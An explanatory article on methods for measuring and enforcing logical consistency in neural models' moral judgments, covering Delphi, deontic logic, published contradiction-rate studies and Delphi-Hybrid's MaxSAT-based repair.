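# Methods for making neural models' moral judgments logically consistent

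## What counts as a contradiction in a machine's moral judgments

A learned ethics model is a neural network that outputs moral judgments. Some of these networks are trained specifically for the task, while others are general language models, like those behind chatbots, that are asked for a verdict. Each judgment evaluates one described action or statement, as in "lying to a customer is wrong" or "leaving a party early is fine." Many judgments that look sensible individually conflict when compared, and researchers have proposed a range of methods for removing these conflicts. Assessing those methods requires a stricter definition of conflict than the everyday one, because some pairs of judgments that look contradictory are not.

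### Delphi, a network trained to judge

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes Delphi, a learned ethics model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds about 1.7 million judgments on everyday situations, which the team compiled from existing datasets. The largest source, Social Chemistry, takes its situations from places such as an advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Paid online crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about these situations, for example that it is rude to run the blender at 5am. Most of the workers were educated, white and American. The team used their judgments unchanged but did not endorse them, because Delphi is meant to predict what such people think rather than establish what is right.

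Delphi is built on T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), in a version with extra training on common-sense questions. It has two main modes. In free-form mode, the input describes an act, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and the output is a class (positive, negative, or discretionary, meaning the choice is up to the individual) with a short phrase such as "it's bad". In yes/no mode, the input contains a judgment, and the output is agreement or disagreement with it. The Norm Bank has about 1.16 million free-form examples and 478,000 yes/no examples. The few remaining examples compare two actions, a use the team did not intend for Delphi. On examples held back from training, Delphi's output matched the crowdworkers' judgment 92.8% of the time.

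Nothing in this design forces two answers to agree. Training compares each output with the label for that one example and adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap, but it never compares two outputs with each other. In use, the network computes each answer from a single text and keeps no record of earlier answers. When its answers are consistent, it is because similar texts lead to similar computations.

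The Delphi team put some logic into the training data. For yes/no mode, they paired each rule of thumb with its negation, so the network learns to accept "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" and to reject "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend". They also varied inflection, punctuation and capital letters so that these details would matter less. But these are more examples to imitate, and a network can imitate most of them and miss some. Delphi reached 98% accuracy in yes/no mode. If its errors fell at random, about 4% of statement-and-negation pairs would contain exactly one error, which means the network would give both statements the same answer. The chance of getting fifty linked statements all right would be about 36%. Real errors cluster, so these figures only illustrate that high accuracy on single judgments does not guarantee consistency across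 many. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a later journal article by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, concludes that future ethical models need a structure that goes beyond simple input and output.

### Kinds of consistency

Researchers use "consistency" for at least six different things.

| Kind | What it requires | An everyday failure | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Not accepting both a statement and its denial | Accepting "it is okay to read your partner's messages" and also "it is not okay to read your partner's messages" | Logical relation |
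| Entailment | Accepting the particular cases of any general rule one accepts | Accepting "stealing is always wrong" but calling the theft of a colleague's lunch fine | Logical relation |
| Transitivity | Ranking acts without going in a circle | Ranking a broken promise as worse than gossip, gossip as worse than lateness, and lateness as worse than a broken promise | Logical relation |
| Paraphrase | The same judgment on the same act in other words | Condemning "skipping a friend's wedding" but not "staying away from the wedding of a friend" | Invariance |
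| Order of options | The same choice when the options swap places | Choosing "tell her the truth" only when it comes first in the list | Invariance |
| Steady framework | The same general theory of right action from case to case | Condemning a white lie to a boss because lying breaks a rule, then approving one to a client because it makes everyone happier | Logical relation, once someone states the theory's principles |

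A set of judgments is logically consistent if they can all be true together. Whether they can depends on relations between judgments with different content. A relation that someone has written down, such as "if A is wrong, then B is wrong", is a constraint. Some constraints rest on a premise about meaning as well as on logic. For example, logic alone does not rule out a circular ranking, in which A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A. Ruling it out requires the assumption that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. A program that checks rankings needs that assumption stated explicitly.

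A single moral judgment is invariant if the verdict stays the same when the wording or the order of options changes but the content does not. A network can be invariant and still contradict itself, for example by condemning all stealing but excusing the theft of a lunch, however the cases are worded. Invariance and logical consistency overlap when two sentences are known to describe the same act, because opposite verdicts on them cannot both be true.

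Paraphrase tests are weakest at establishing that two wordings ask the same question. *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models* (2024) used a language model to write the paraphrases, then measured how similar the reworded questions were to each other as a baseline. The questions were more alike than the answers, so the rewording alone does not explain why the answers varied. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used a simpler test, which checks whether a model gives the same yes/no verdict for both wordings. Each of five recent model families did so on at least nine pairs out of ten.

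*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) distinguishes three ethical frameworks by how each judges lying. Deontology judges an act by whether it conforms to moral rules, so a strict deontologist rejects a lie even when the truth does harm. Utilitarianism judges by outcomes alone and favours the lie if it prevents harm and raises overall happiness. Virtue ethics judges by character, and an honest person tells the truth because honesty is part of being a good person. Judgments that rest on different frameworks need not contradict each other, and often they coincide. A contradiction appears only when the framework's principle is added to the judgments as a premise. Nokhiz et al. therefore fix one framework, put three variants of a scenario to a model, translate the answers into logical statements and compare these in pairs. This works best when the framework yields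 definite rules. Virtue ethics may balance truthfulness against the wish to spare someone harm, so two different answers can more easily both be faithful to it.

### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out a traditional scheme that derives all the other terms from obligation. Write O(A) for "A is obligatory" and ¬ for "not". Then:

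- A is forbidden when not doing it is obligatory: O(¬A).
- A is permissible when not doing it is not obligatory: ¬O(¬A).
- A is optional when neither doing it nor leaving it undone is obligatory: ¬O(A) and ¬O(¬A).

Every act is then obligatory, optional or forbidden, and never more than one of these. The truth of three ordinary sentences depends on which it is:

| Status of A | "You must do A" | "You must not do A" | "You may do A" |
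|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | true | false | true |
| Optional | false | false | true |
| Forbidden | false | true | false |

"You must not do A" and "you may do A" are contradictories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* defines as sentences that cannot both be true and cannot both be false. "You must do A" and "you must not do A" are only contraries, because they cannot both be true but can both be false. For example, both are false if A is bringing a cake to the office, which is neither required nor forbidden. A model can therefore reject both of these sentences without contradicting itself, but it contradicts itself if it accepts both.

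A test that asks the same question in positive and negative form can mistake a consistent view for a contradiction. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, put 14 dilemmas to 16 models as pairs such as "The hospital should override the refusal" and "The hospital should not override the refusal". They reverse the score on the negated sentence, so that agreeing with "should" and disagreeing with "should not" both count as 1. A consistent model should then get the same score on both forms. But a model that considers the act optional rejects both sentences and scores 0 on one and 1 on the other, which the measure counts as maximum instability. Elkins and Chun recognize this problem and treat their measure as an upper bound on instability. Of 198 answers labelled by humans, only one explicitly judged the act merely permissible. The instability they found is therefore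 mostly real, though a test with many questions about optional acts could give a different result.

Delphi's training pairs include both contradictories and contraries. "Okay" and "wrong" are roughly contradictories. The team also turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", and kind and rude are contraries, since most acts are neither. It is sound to train the network to label the second sentence false because the first is true, but it would be a mistake to infer that an act is kind because the network labels it not rude.

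Delphi's three classes also don't match the three statuses in the table. Delphi rates driving a friend to the airport as good, but few people would call it a duty. When the team merged the positive and discretionary classes, leaving roughly a choice between permissible and forbidden, free-form accuracy rose from 80.4% to 93.5%. So about two thirds of the errors confused good actions with merely allowed ones, which rarely produces a contradiction in the strict sense.

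The traditional scheme rests on one substantive principle, that obligations never conflict, so O(A) and O(¬A) are never both true. Philosophers dispute this principle because moral dilemmas seem to be counterexamples. Someone who has promised to be in two places at once may have two real duties and no way to meet both. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) used a logic solver, a program that checks whether a set of statements can all be true, to find such cases in classic novels. A dilemma qualified if either duty could be met alone but not both together, and 156 of 185 candidates did. A model that affirms both duties in one of these stories may be describing it accurately, and a method that counts every such pair as an error assumes the disputed principle.

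### When added detail changes the verdict

Delphi classifies "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. Most people would give the same three verdicts, but a naive entailment check would flag the second as contradicting the first, because killing a bear to save a child is a way of killing a bear. "Killing a bear is wrong" normally means that it is wrong except in special circumstances, such as saving a child. Philosophers and logicians call such judgments defeasible, because further information can overturn them without showing that they were mistaken as general guidance.

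Jiang and colleagues tested this on 259 situations, which they wrote by taking a simple act and changing its context. Delphi's accuracy was 88.7%, against 75.4% for the better of two set-ups of OpenAI's GPT-3. GPT-3 tended to keep its default verdict as the context grew more complicated. For example, it disapproved of mowing the lawn at night even for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere. Counting only changed verdicts would make GPT-3 look more consistent than Delphi, even though its judgments were less accurate.

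Other details should not change the judgment. If everyone has the right to own property, then poor people have it, whatever the context. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities and found that Delphi's outputs denied the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor or homeless people. Both kinds of case have much the same grammar, a general statement followed by a narrower one, but they differ in whether the added detail is morally relevant. No rule of logic decides that, so someone has to judge it, either case by case or in advance when writing the constraints.

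### Consistency is not validity

A model that judges every act permissible, including murder, can be logically consistent. It says that theft is permissible and that theft is not forbidden, and its answers are invariant to rewording and reordering. It satisfies "if A is wrong, then B is wrong" for any A and B, because it never judges A wrong. In deontic terms, it treats every act as optional, which the traditional scheme allows. Showing that the model is mistaken requires a premise that some particular act is wrong, and that premise comes from ethics rather than logic.

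The model lacks validity, meaning that its judgments are not right by a standard outside the model. That standard may be human agreement, as with Delphi's 92.8%, or a reference answer, and it can have faults of its own. When two judgments contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, so a contradiction proves an error even if no one knows the right answer. It does not show which judgment to give up, and the absence of contradictions does not show whether the judgments are right.

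In real models too, steadier verdicts do not always come with better accuracy. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small language model to argue about their dilemmas, rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated best. Afterwards, swapping the order of options reversed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous scenarios, down from 14.3%, but its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. This result concerns sensitivity to option order and does not directly test logical consistency. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) offers weak evidence that steadiness and accuracy go together. In its pilot with six OpenAI models on 300 scenarios, steadier use of one framework correlated with accuracy only two percentage points higher.

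### Remedies outside and inside the network

The proposed methods fall into two groups. Methods in the first group leave the network unchanged and use a separate program to collect many of its judgments, compare them with stated constraints, explicit rules or past cases, and keep, reject or correct them. Delphi-Hybrid, for example, passes Delphi's judgments to a solver. Methods in the second group change the network's own computation so that its answers are more consistent before any program checks them. Developers can train the network on logical constraints, shift its internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs, or edit a few of its stored parameters.

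## How contradictions are detected and how often they occur

To find out whether a remedy works, researchers need to know how often a model contradicts itself without one. A full measurement has four steps. First, researchers write sets of related items, such as a statement and its negation, or one dilemma in several wordings. Second, they put each item to the model, preferably many times, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. (A setting called temperature controls this randomness; at zero, the model always picks the most likely word.) Third, they decide which answers conflict. Fourth, they estimate how much conflict would appear if they repeated a single wording, and subtract it. Published contradiction rates range from zero to 78%, and much of that variation comes from how each study carries out these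 steps.

### From answers to a rate

For example, a researcher might ask a model ten times whether it agrees that Ana should report a colleague for padding his expenses, and ten times whether it agrees that she should not.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Share of answers in favour of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana should report him" | 8 | 2 | 0.8 |
| "Ana should not report him" | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |

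Disagreeing with the second statement counts here as favouring the report, leaving optional acts aside. Three common measures then give the following results.

- **Flip rate** is the share of answers that differ from a reference verdict. Take the majority verdict on the first statement, in favour of reporting, as the reference. Five of the ten answers to the second statement differ from it, a flip rate of 50%. But two of the ten answers to the first statement differ from it too, so repetition alone produces 20%, and the change of wording accounts for the other 30 points.
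- **The Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI)** of Elkins and Chun is the largest gap between framings: NSI = max P(f) − min P(f), where P(f) is the share of answers favouring the act under framing f. Here it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.
- **Normalized entropy** describes how widely repeated answers to a single question spread: NE = −(1/log K) Σ pₖ log pₖ, where K is the number of possible verdicts and pₖ the share of answers giving verdict k. It is 0 when all answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The first statement scores 0.72 and the second scores 1. Because it never compares two wordings, it measures background variation and not contradiction.

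With ten answers per statement, a gap of 0.3 on a single dilemma is weak evidence because it is only about one and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). A study therefore needs many dilemmas or many more answers per statement.

The baseline also has to be calculated in the same way as the flip rate. If a model gives its usual verdict 80% of the time, a new answer differs from the usual one in 20% of cases, two answers differ from each other in 32%, and three answers are not unanimous in 48%. A researcher who calculates the flip rate by comparing each new answer with the usual one, but the baseline by checking whether three answers are unanimous, will underestimate the effect of wording.

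### Delphi and the questionnaires

Early evidence of contradictions in Delphi came more from examples than from rates. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) gave Delphi standard psychological questionnaires about morality. For one questionnaire, they turned each statement into ten prompts and gave Delphi a point for each answer that supported the statement and half a point for each neutral answer. The claim that an action can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures scored 10 out of 10, but the same claim about a religious tradition scored 3.5.

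Those scores are odd but logically consistent, since a person may trust scripture more than tradition. But Delphi also disagreed with two statements, one of which must be true: that an action "can never be wrong" if it conforms to the traditions of society, and that such an action "may be wrong".

Simple negation gave Delphi much less trouble. When Fraser and colleagues tried a second questionnaire, Delphi accepted all the statements and rejected almost all their direct negations, as expected from its training on pairs of statements and their negations. They had to add milder opposites, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history", to get any differences. Delphi had learned direct negation better than these closely related forms of opposition.

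### Scoring similarity instead of contradiction

In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce moral consistency to one number per model. They took 10,000 moral questions from an existing dataset, had a language model write five paraphrases of each, and collected answers from 11 models. For every question and answer, they generated a rule of thumb that the answer seemed to follow. They computed the similarity of every two rules with an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. The embedding model had extra training on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

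Semantic graph entropy (SaGE) combines these similarities. For n rules, with sim(i, j) the similarity of rules i and j, the published formulas are:

- pᵢ = Σⱼ sim(i, j) / Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(i, j), the share of the total similarity that belongs to rule i
- λ = Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(i, j) / (n(n − 1)), roughly the average similarity
- I = λ Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ
- SaGE = 1 − I / log n

The formulas as printed do not give higher scores for more consistency, as they are supposed to. Five identical rules give pᵢ = 0.2 and λ = 25/20 = 1.25, so SaGE comes to 2.25. The third formula lacks the minus sign that entropy normally carries, and adding it gives −0.25. The published scores all lie between 0 and 1, so the actual calculation was presumably different. The underlying idea is also flawed, because the entropy of the pᵢ is highest whenever the rules are equally similar to one another, whether they are all alike or all equally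 different. The score therefore has to rely mostly on the average similarity to measure consistency.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest SaGE score, 0.681, when the measure was applied directly to answers. When it was applied to the rules of thumb, Llama-2-13b scored highest, at 0.575. Bonagiri (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, interprets the 0.681 as meaning that the model is inconsistent more than 30% of the time, which is a mistake, because the score is an average similarity, not a frequency. "You should tell your friend" and "you should not tell your friend" share most of their words and can be scored as similar, while two compatible pieces of advice can be scored as different. SaGE scores on the rules correlated at 0.59 with human ratings of whether two answers meant the same, which is better than older text-similarity measures but too weak for counting contradictions.

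In one experiment in the thesis, raising the temperature made answers to a repeated question less alike, as expected, but hardly changed how alike the answers to paraphrases were. Rewording therefore affected the answers in a way that random sampling does not explain.

### For and against the same act

Asking about an act and its negation gives a clearer standard. Elkins and Chun tested eight American models, four Chinese models, and four small open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Each model answered 14 dilemmas in four framings, 30 times per framing. In one dilemma, a repairman who cannot pay for his daughter's surgery could easily rob a store. Two framings were that he should rob it and that he should not. The other two added the goal: he should save his daughter even if that means robbing the store, or he should not save her if it does.

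The small models disagreed with "should" about 76% of the time and with "should not" about 77% of the time, so the word "not" made almost no difference. The study scored disagreement with "should not" as favouring the act, so by its count they favoured the act in 24% of answers to "should" and 77% of answers to "should not". Elkins and Chun measure this inconsistency as p₀ + p₁ − 1, where p₀ and p₁ are the rates of agreement with the two statements. A consistent model scores zero, whichever view it holds. The small models scored −0.54 because they rejected both statements too often. The American models scored −0.08 and the Chinese models +0.16.

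Across all four framings, NSI ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two of the small models. Because NSI is a maximum minus a minimum, it cannot be negative, and chance alone pushes it above zero. To correct for this, Elkins and Chun simulated models on which framing had no effect and subtracted the average simulated NSI, which was between 0.02 and 0.11 depending on the model. Every model's NSI was still above chance. They also tried setting the temperature to zero on seven models, and this did not lower NSI.

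Scoring errors are a bigger problem than chance. Human coders read 198 of the answers in full and found that 39 of the 102 scored as favouring the act did not favour it, including 25 whose reasoning opposed it. The scoring wrongly counted answers as favouring the act in none of nine cases for the plain "should" framing, but in 26 of 57 for the longer negated framing. By the coders' count, the small models favoured the act under negation about as often as the commercial ones did, 32% to 36% of the time. Many of the large reversals therefore come from answers whose chosen option and written reasoning disagree. This contradiction within a single answer occurred in 32% of the small models' coded answers and in less than 5% of the other models'. The answer format may encourage it, because the models had to choose an option before writing their reasoning.

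Larger models also lean towards rejection. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people. In its second study, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so rephrasing the question changed the decision even though the physical action stayed the same. People showed no such tendency. The study suggests that the companies' later training of their models may have introduced this bias.

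Researchers dispute whether such a result concerns morality at all. Huang (2026), in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*, attributes the bias to the form of the question and denies that the moral judgment shifts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change answers, and concluded that earlier claims about models' moral preferences do not stand. Users get contradictory verdicts whatever the cause, but the cause affects how to fix them. If the answer format produces the conflict, a better format might remove it without changing what the model has learned about right and wrong.

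### The same story retold

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, worked with 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) assigned the fault to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the posts in 11 ways. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and judged that every one preserved the central conflict.

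Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from another point of view flipped 24.3%, but these versions also dropped the forum's vocabulary, so the flips may not be due to point of view alone. Short additions meant to sway the verdict flipped 10.8%. Some of those flips may be reasonable, since a line like "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" is at least weak evidence that the narrator did. Others are harder to defend. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him.

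Changing the instructions affected verdicts as much as changing the story did. Asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts, and moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing directions, flipped 22.5%. With no instructions, the models wrote free-form advice, and 55% of verdicts changed. Some of those changes are probably sorting errors, because a language model had to assign each piece of advice to a verdict, and two people who did the same job agreed only 66% of the time.

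Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the share of posts on which three identical runs were not unanimous as their baseline. It averaged 8.3%, ranging from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 13.4% for DeepSeek, and they concluded that small edits have little effect beyond ordinary noise. As described earlier, this baseline does not match their flip rate, which compares one new answer with the majority of three. If a post has two plausible verdicts, repetition alone would produce flips at between one third and two thirds of the baseline rate. For GPT-4.1 that is at most 2.6%, compared with a flip rate of 7.3% for small edits. The edits probably have a real but modest effect on that model.

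Verdicts flipped more often in close cases. The researchers used normalized entropy to measure how much repeated answers to 200 posts varied. Posts with more variation before editing flipped more often afterward, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.49 depending on the model. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54% of the time, compared with 9% for verdicts against the other party. More than half of the flips (58%) changed whether the narrator was to blame.

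Newer models appear more consistent, but the evidence is limited. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* found 90–100% agreement between paraphrases but tested only ten pairs. A model that agrees on only three quarters of all such pairs would still agree on all ten about 6% of the time. Across three repeated runs, verdicts varied on at most 7 of 100 scenarios. The study also tested ten scenarios in three versions each, changing details such as the person's nationality, age or criminal record. Without extended reasoning, verdicts differed between versions in one to three of the ten scenarios, depending on the model. With extended reasoning, they differed in one. Some of these differences may be justified, because a criminal record, unlike nationality, can be relevant to the case.

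### Translating answers into logic

Nokhiz and colleagues try to test directly whether two written answers can both be true, which none of the measures above does. They wrote four scenarios and, for each of three ethical frameworks, three prompts arguing in that framework's terms. Three open models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, answered the prompts. Agents built on Google's Gemini and human annotators then translated the answers into modal logic, a family of logics that covers necessity and possibility and includes deontic logic. Comparing the three answers in each set gives 108 pairs.

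The headline rate of 78% comes from a single scenario judged under deontology, in which 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. In that scenario, someone lies to a dying mother with dementia about her husband's death. Adding up the published results gives 19 conflicts in 108 pairs (18%), with nine under deontology, seven under utilitarianism and three under virtue ethics. The prompts also differ in more than wording. One condemns the lie as a breach of duty and asks whether this is morally correct, while another asks the same about telling the truth, so the models were judging different acts.

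Two of the study's worked examples show how translation can create a conflict. In the dementia scenario, Llama wrote in one answer that moral correctness depends on motivations and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. The translation turned each "depends on" into "if and only if". Together, the formulas make a fact about the decision equivalent to an obligation, which Nokhiz and colleagues treat as a failure to align. But both formulas can be true at once, so they do not strictly contradict each other. The pair still counts towards the 78%, since all three of Llama's pairs in that set count as conflicts.

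The other example concerns a library budget. Llama called it "morally justifiable" to fund small branches, and elsewhere said that favouring busy branches could be justifiable too. These views are consistent, because both ways of spending the money can be permissible. The conflict arose because the translation recorded the first view as an obligation.

Even a fairly accurate detector can mislead when real contradictions are rare. If a share c of pairs conflict, and the detector catches a share s of those while wrongly flagging a share f of the rest, the measured contradiction rate is s·c + f·(1 − c). Suppose 5% of pairs conflict, and the detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 15% of the consistent pairs. The measured rate is then 19%, and about three quarters of the flagged pairs are false alarms. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that translation loses nuance when an answer is hedged,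 but they do not estimate its error rate.

Language models can also misclassify answers when used as judges. Elkins and Chun asked GPT-4o-mini to classify the answers their human coders had labelled, and it matched the coders 81% of the time. It did well on clear support and clear opposition but never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal. It therefore labelled hedged answers as firm ones, which conflict more easily. A newer judge, GPT-5-mini, sorted all the answers into two categories.

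### Why the rates differ

| Study | What changed between items | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elkins and Chun | "should" to "should not" | four small open models | act favoured in 24%, then 77% of answers |
| Elkins and Chun | "should" to "should not" | eight American commercial models | act favoured in 25%, then 34% of answers |
| Nokhiz and colleagues | the argument, within one framework | three open models, 7 to 20 billion parameters | 18% of pairs in conflict |
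| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | small details | four large models | 7.5% of verdicts flipped |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | point of view | the same four | 24.3% of verdicts flipped |
| *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* | wording only | five frontier models of 2026 | at most 1 pair in 10 differed |

The kind of change alone explains much of the difference in flip rates. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found rates from 7.5% to 55% with the same four models and the same forum. The choice of cases and the number of possible verdicts also matter. Elkins and Chun picked dilemmas without an obvious answer, where verdicts flip most easily. A model choosing among five verdicts also has more ways to change its answer than one choosing between two.

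The smallest models did worst in the negation test, but model size accounted for only a quarter of the variation in NSI. The smallest models also ran in a compressed form, which may have worsened their scores. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, scored 0.71, worse than one of the small open models. Reasoning before answering helped in one comparison, where Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with it and 0.47 without. It helped less in the Reddit study, where four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed.

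### What a test of a remedy needs

Because contradiction rates depend heavily on method, tests of a remedy must use the same items, answer format and conflict detector for the models with and without it. Some of the items should involve logical relations that the remedy did not use. Delphi, for example, handled direct negations well after training on them but still rejected both "can never be wrong" and "may be wrong", a contradiction that a test of direct negations alone would have missed.

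The test also needs a check on accuracy, because a model that approves of everything never contradicts itself. Researchers can compare the repaired model's verdicts with human labels on cases where people largely agree. They also need a resampling baseline, computed exactly as the conflict rate is, before and after the repair, because a repair that only makes a model less random will lower the raw conflict rate without changing the effect of wording. If software decides what counts as a conflict, people should also check samples of the pairs it flagged and the pairs it passed, so that a drop in the detector's errors is not mistaken for a more consistent model.

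## Delphi-Hybrid: selecting a consistent set of judgments with a solver

Delphi-Hybrid leaves Delphi's network unchanged and adds a program around it. For each query, the program collects Delphi's judgments on the event, its rewordings and its parts, and adds verdicts from a set of hand-written moral rules. A solver then discards some of these judgments to reduce the conflict among them, and the majority judgment among the rest becomes the answer. Jiang and colleagues designed the system to address mistakes that people rarely make and that tend to occur on unusual queries, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs".

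Delphi-Hybrid's combination of judgments and rules draws on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951, Rawls proposed looking for patterns in many people's judgments about particular cases, which is roughly what Delphi's training does. Such judgments can contain shared prejudices, so he later argued that general principles and particular judgments should correct each other, a method called reflective equilibrium. Delphi-Hybrid's rules stand in for the principles, but when the solver discards a judgment, neither Delphi nor the rules change, so the correction doesn't carry over to the next query.

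### MaxSAT on three constraints

A satisfiability solver looks for a way to make a set of statements true together. If there is none, it returns only a failure result. MaxSAT is the problem of finding the best compromise in such cases. *MaxSAT, Hard and Soft Constraints* (Li and Manyà, 2021) defines a weighted version in which each constraint has a positive weight and the task is to mark each statement true or false so that the satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

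Suppose a model accepts both "lying is always wrong" and "lying to keep a surprise party secret is fine". This gives three constraints, with weights made up for the example:

- Accept "lying is always wrong" (weight 3).
- Accept "lying to keep a surprise party secret is fine" (weight 1).
- Do not accept both (weight 2).

No choice satisfies all three, so the solver compares the totals.

| "Always wrong" | "Surprise party is fine" | Weights satisfied | Total |
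|---|---|---|---|
| accept | accept | 3 + 1 | 4 |
| accept | reject | 3 + 2 | 5 |
| reject | accept | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| reject | reject | 2 | 2 |

The best choice keeps the general rule and gives up the exception, which many people would consider backwards. The weights alone produce this result. If all three constraints had equal weight, the first three rows would tie, because each satisfies two constraints.

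The ban on accepting both statements is a soft constraint, so other weights can override it. If its weight were 0.5, accepting both would score higher, by 4 to 3.5. *Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2025) treats a hard constraint as having infinite weight. Making the ban a hard constraint would exclude the first row whatever the other weights were.

The number of rows doubles with each extra statement, so 20 statements give about a million. Li and Manyà describe branch and bound, a common way to avoid checking them all. The solver sets one statement at a time to true or false, and abandons a partial choice once the penalty for its unavoidable violations reaches that of the best complete choice so far. Delphi-Hybrid's problems are small by comparison. The two graphs that Jiang and colleagues show have about ten judgments each, so a computer could check every combination almost instantly.

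### From an event to a graph of judgments

The program first prompts GPT-3 with three worked examples to paraphrase the event. It keeps a paraphrase only if its length is similar to the original's, the participants have the same roles, and a natural language inference model predicts that the two sentences entail each other. The last test is meant to ensure that both sentences describe the same situation.

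The program then splits the event into parts, using grammatical tags and linking words such as "because", "if", "when", "by" and "for". The main part contains the leading verb, the act being judged, and the secondary part contains the rest. For example, the program would split "Performing genocide if it creates jobs" into "performing genocide" and "it creates jobs", so that Delphi can judge the genocide without the distracting benefit.

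Next, a language model called COMET generates common-sense inferences about the event. Its developers trained it on 1.33 million pieces of everyday knowledge, each linking an event to something that typically causes it, follows from it or describes the people involved. Delphi-Hybrid uses 11 types of link and generates five inferences for each, or 55 per event. For shooting a bear to save a child, the inferences include that the person needed a gun beforehand and that others see the person as brave.

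The program searches these inferences for morally significant words and counts them by category. Jiang and colleagues call the list of counts a moral saliency vector. Hand-written rules convert the counts into verdicts. One rule returns "neutral" if the inferences point more strongly to protecting consciousness than to killing, because saving lives may justify a killing.

Finally, Delphi classifies the event, its paraphrases and its parts as positive, neutral or negative, where neutral is the discretionary class described earlier. Every verdict from Delphi or a rule becomes a node in a moral constraint graph. The program draws an edge between two nodes if their verdicts violate one of three relations:

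- **Identity:** both nodes express the same moral concept.
- **Entailment:** one node entails the other, though they express different concepts.
- **Contradiction:** the nodes are "fundamentally in tension".

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the process with "shooting a bear to save your child". The table lists the nodes in their example, with the weights the system gives each type of node.

| Node | Source | Verdict | Weight |
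|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting a bear to save your child | Delphi, event | negative | 3 |
| Defending your child by shooting a bear | Delphi, paraphrase | neutral | 3 |
| Shooting a bear | Delphi, part | negative | 1 |
| Save your child | Delphi, part | positive | 1 |
| Killing, first version | rule | negative | 1 |
| Killing, second version | rule | neutral | 1 |
| Pain | rule | neutral | 1 |
| Law-abiding | rule | neutral | 1 |
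| Moral valency (how good or bad the event seems overall) | rule | neutral | 1 |

Delphi's direct answer is negative, and the system's final answer is neutral. GPT-3's paraphrase uses "defending", which presents the shooting more favourably than "shooting a bear to save" does, and Delphi's verdict changes with the wording. The entailment filter cannot remove this effect, because two sentences can entail each other and still differ in tone.

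Some pairs in the table are in tension without being logically inconsistent. Shooting a bear can be bad and saving a child good, even when one act does both. Shooting a bear can also be wrong in general but acceptable for a child's sake, because the general judgment allows exceptions. A program that always removed one judgment from such a pair would discard correct moral information, which is a good reason to make the constraints soft, as Jiang and colleagues did.

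### What the solver maximizes

For each node i, the variable xᵢ is 1 if the solver keeps the node and 0 if it drops it. For each pair of nodes in conflict, xᵢⱼ is 1 if the solver has resolved the conflict by dropping at least one of them. The solver looks for the values that

maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, subject to xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

The first sum covers all nodes, and the second covers only conflicting pairs. If the solver keeps both nodes of a pair, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0, so xᵢⱼ must be 0 and the pair adds nothing to the second sum. If the solver drops one or both, xᵢⱼ can be 1.

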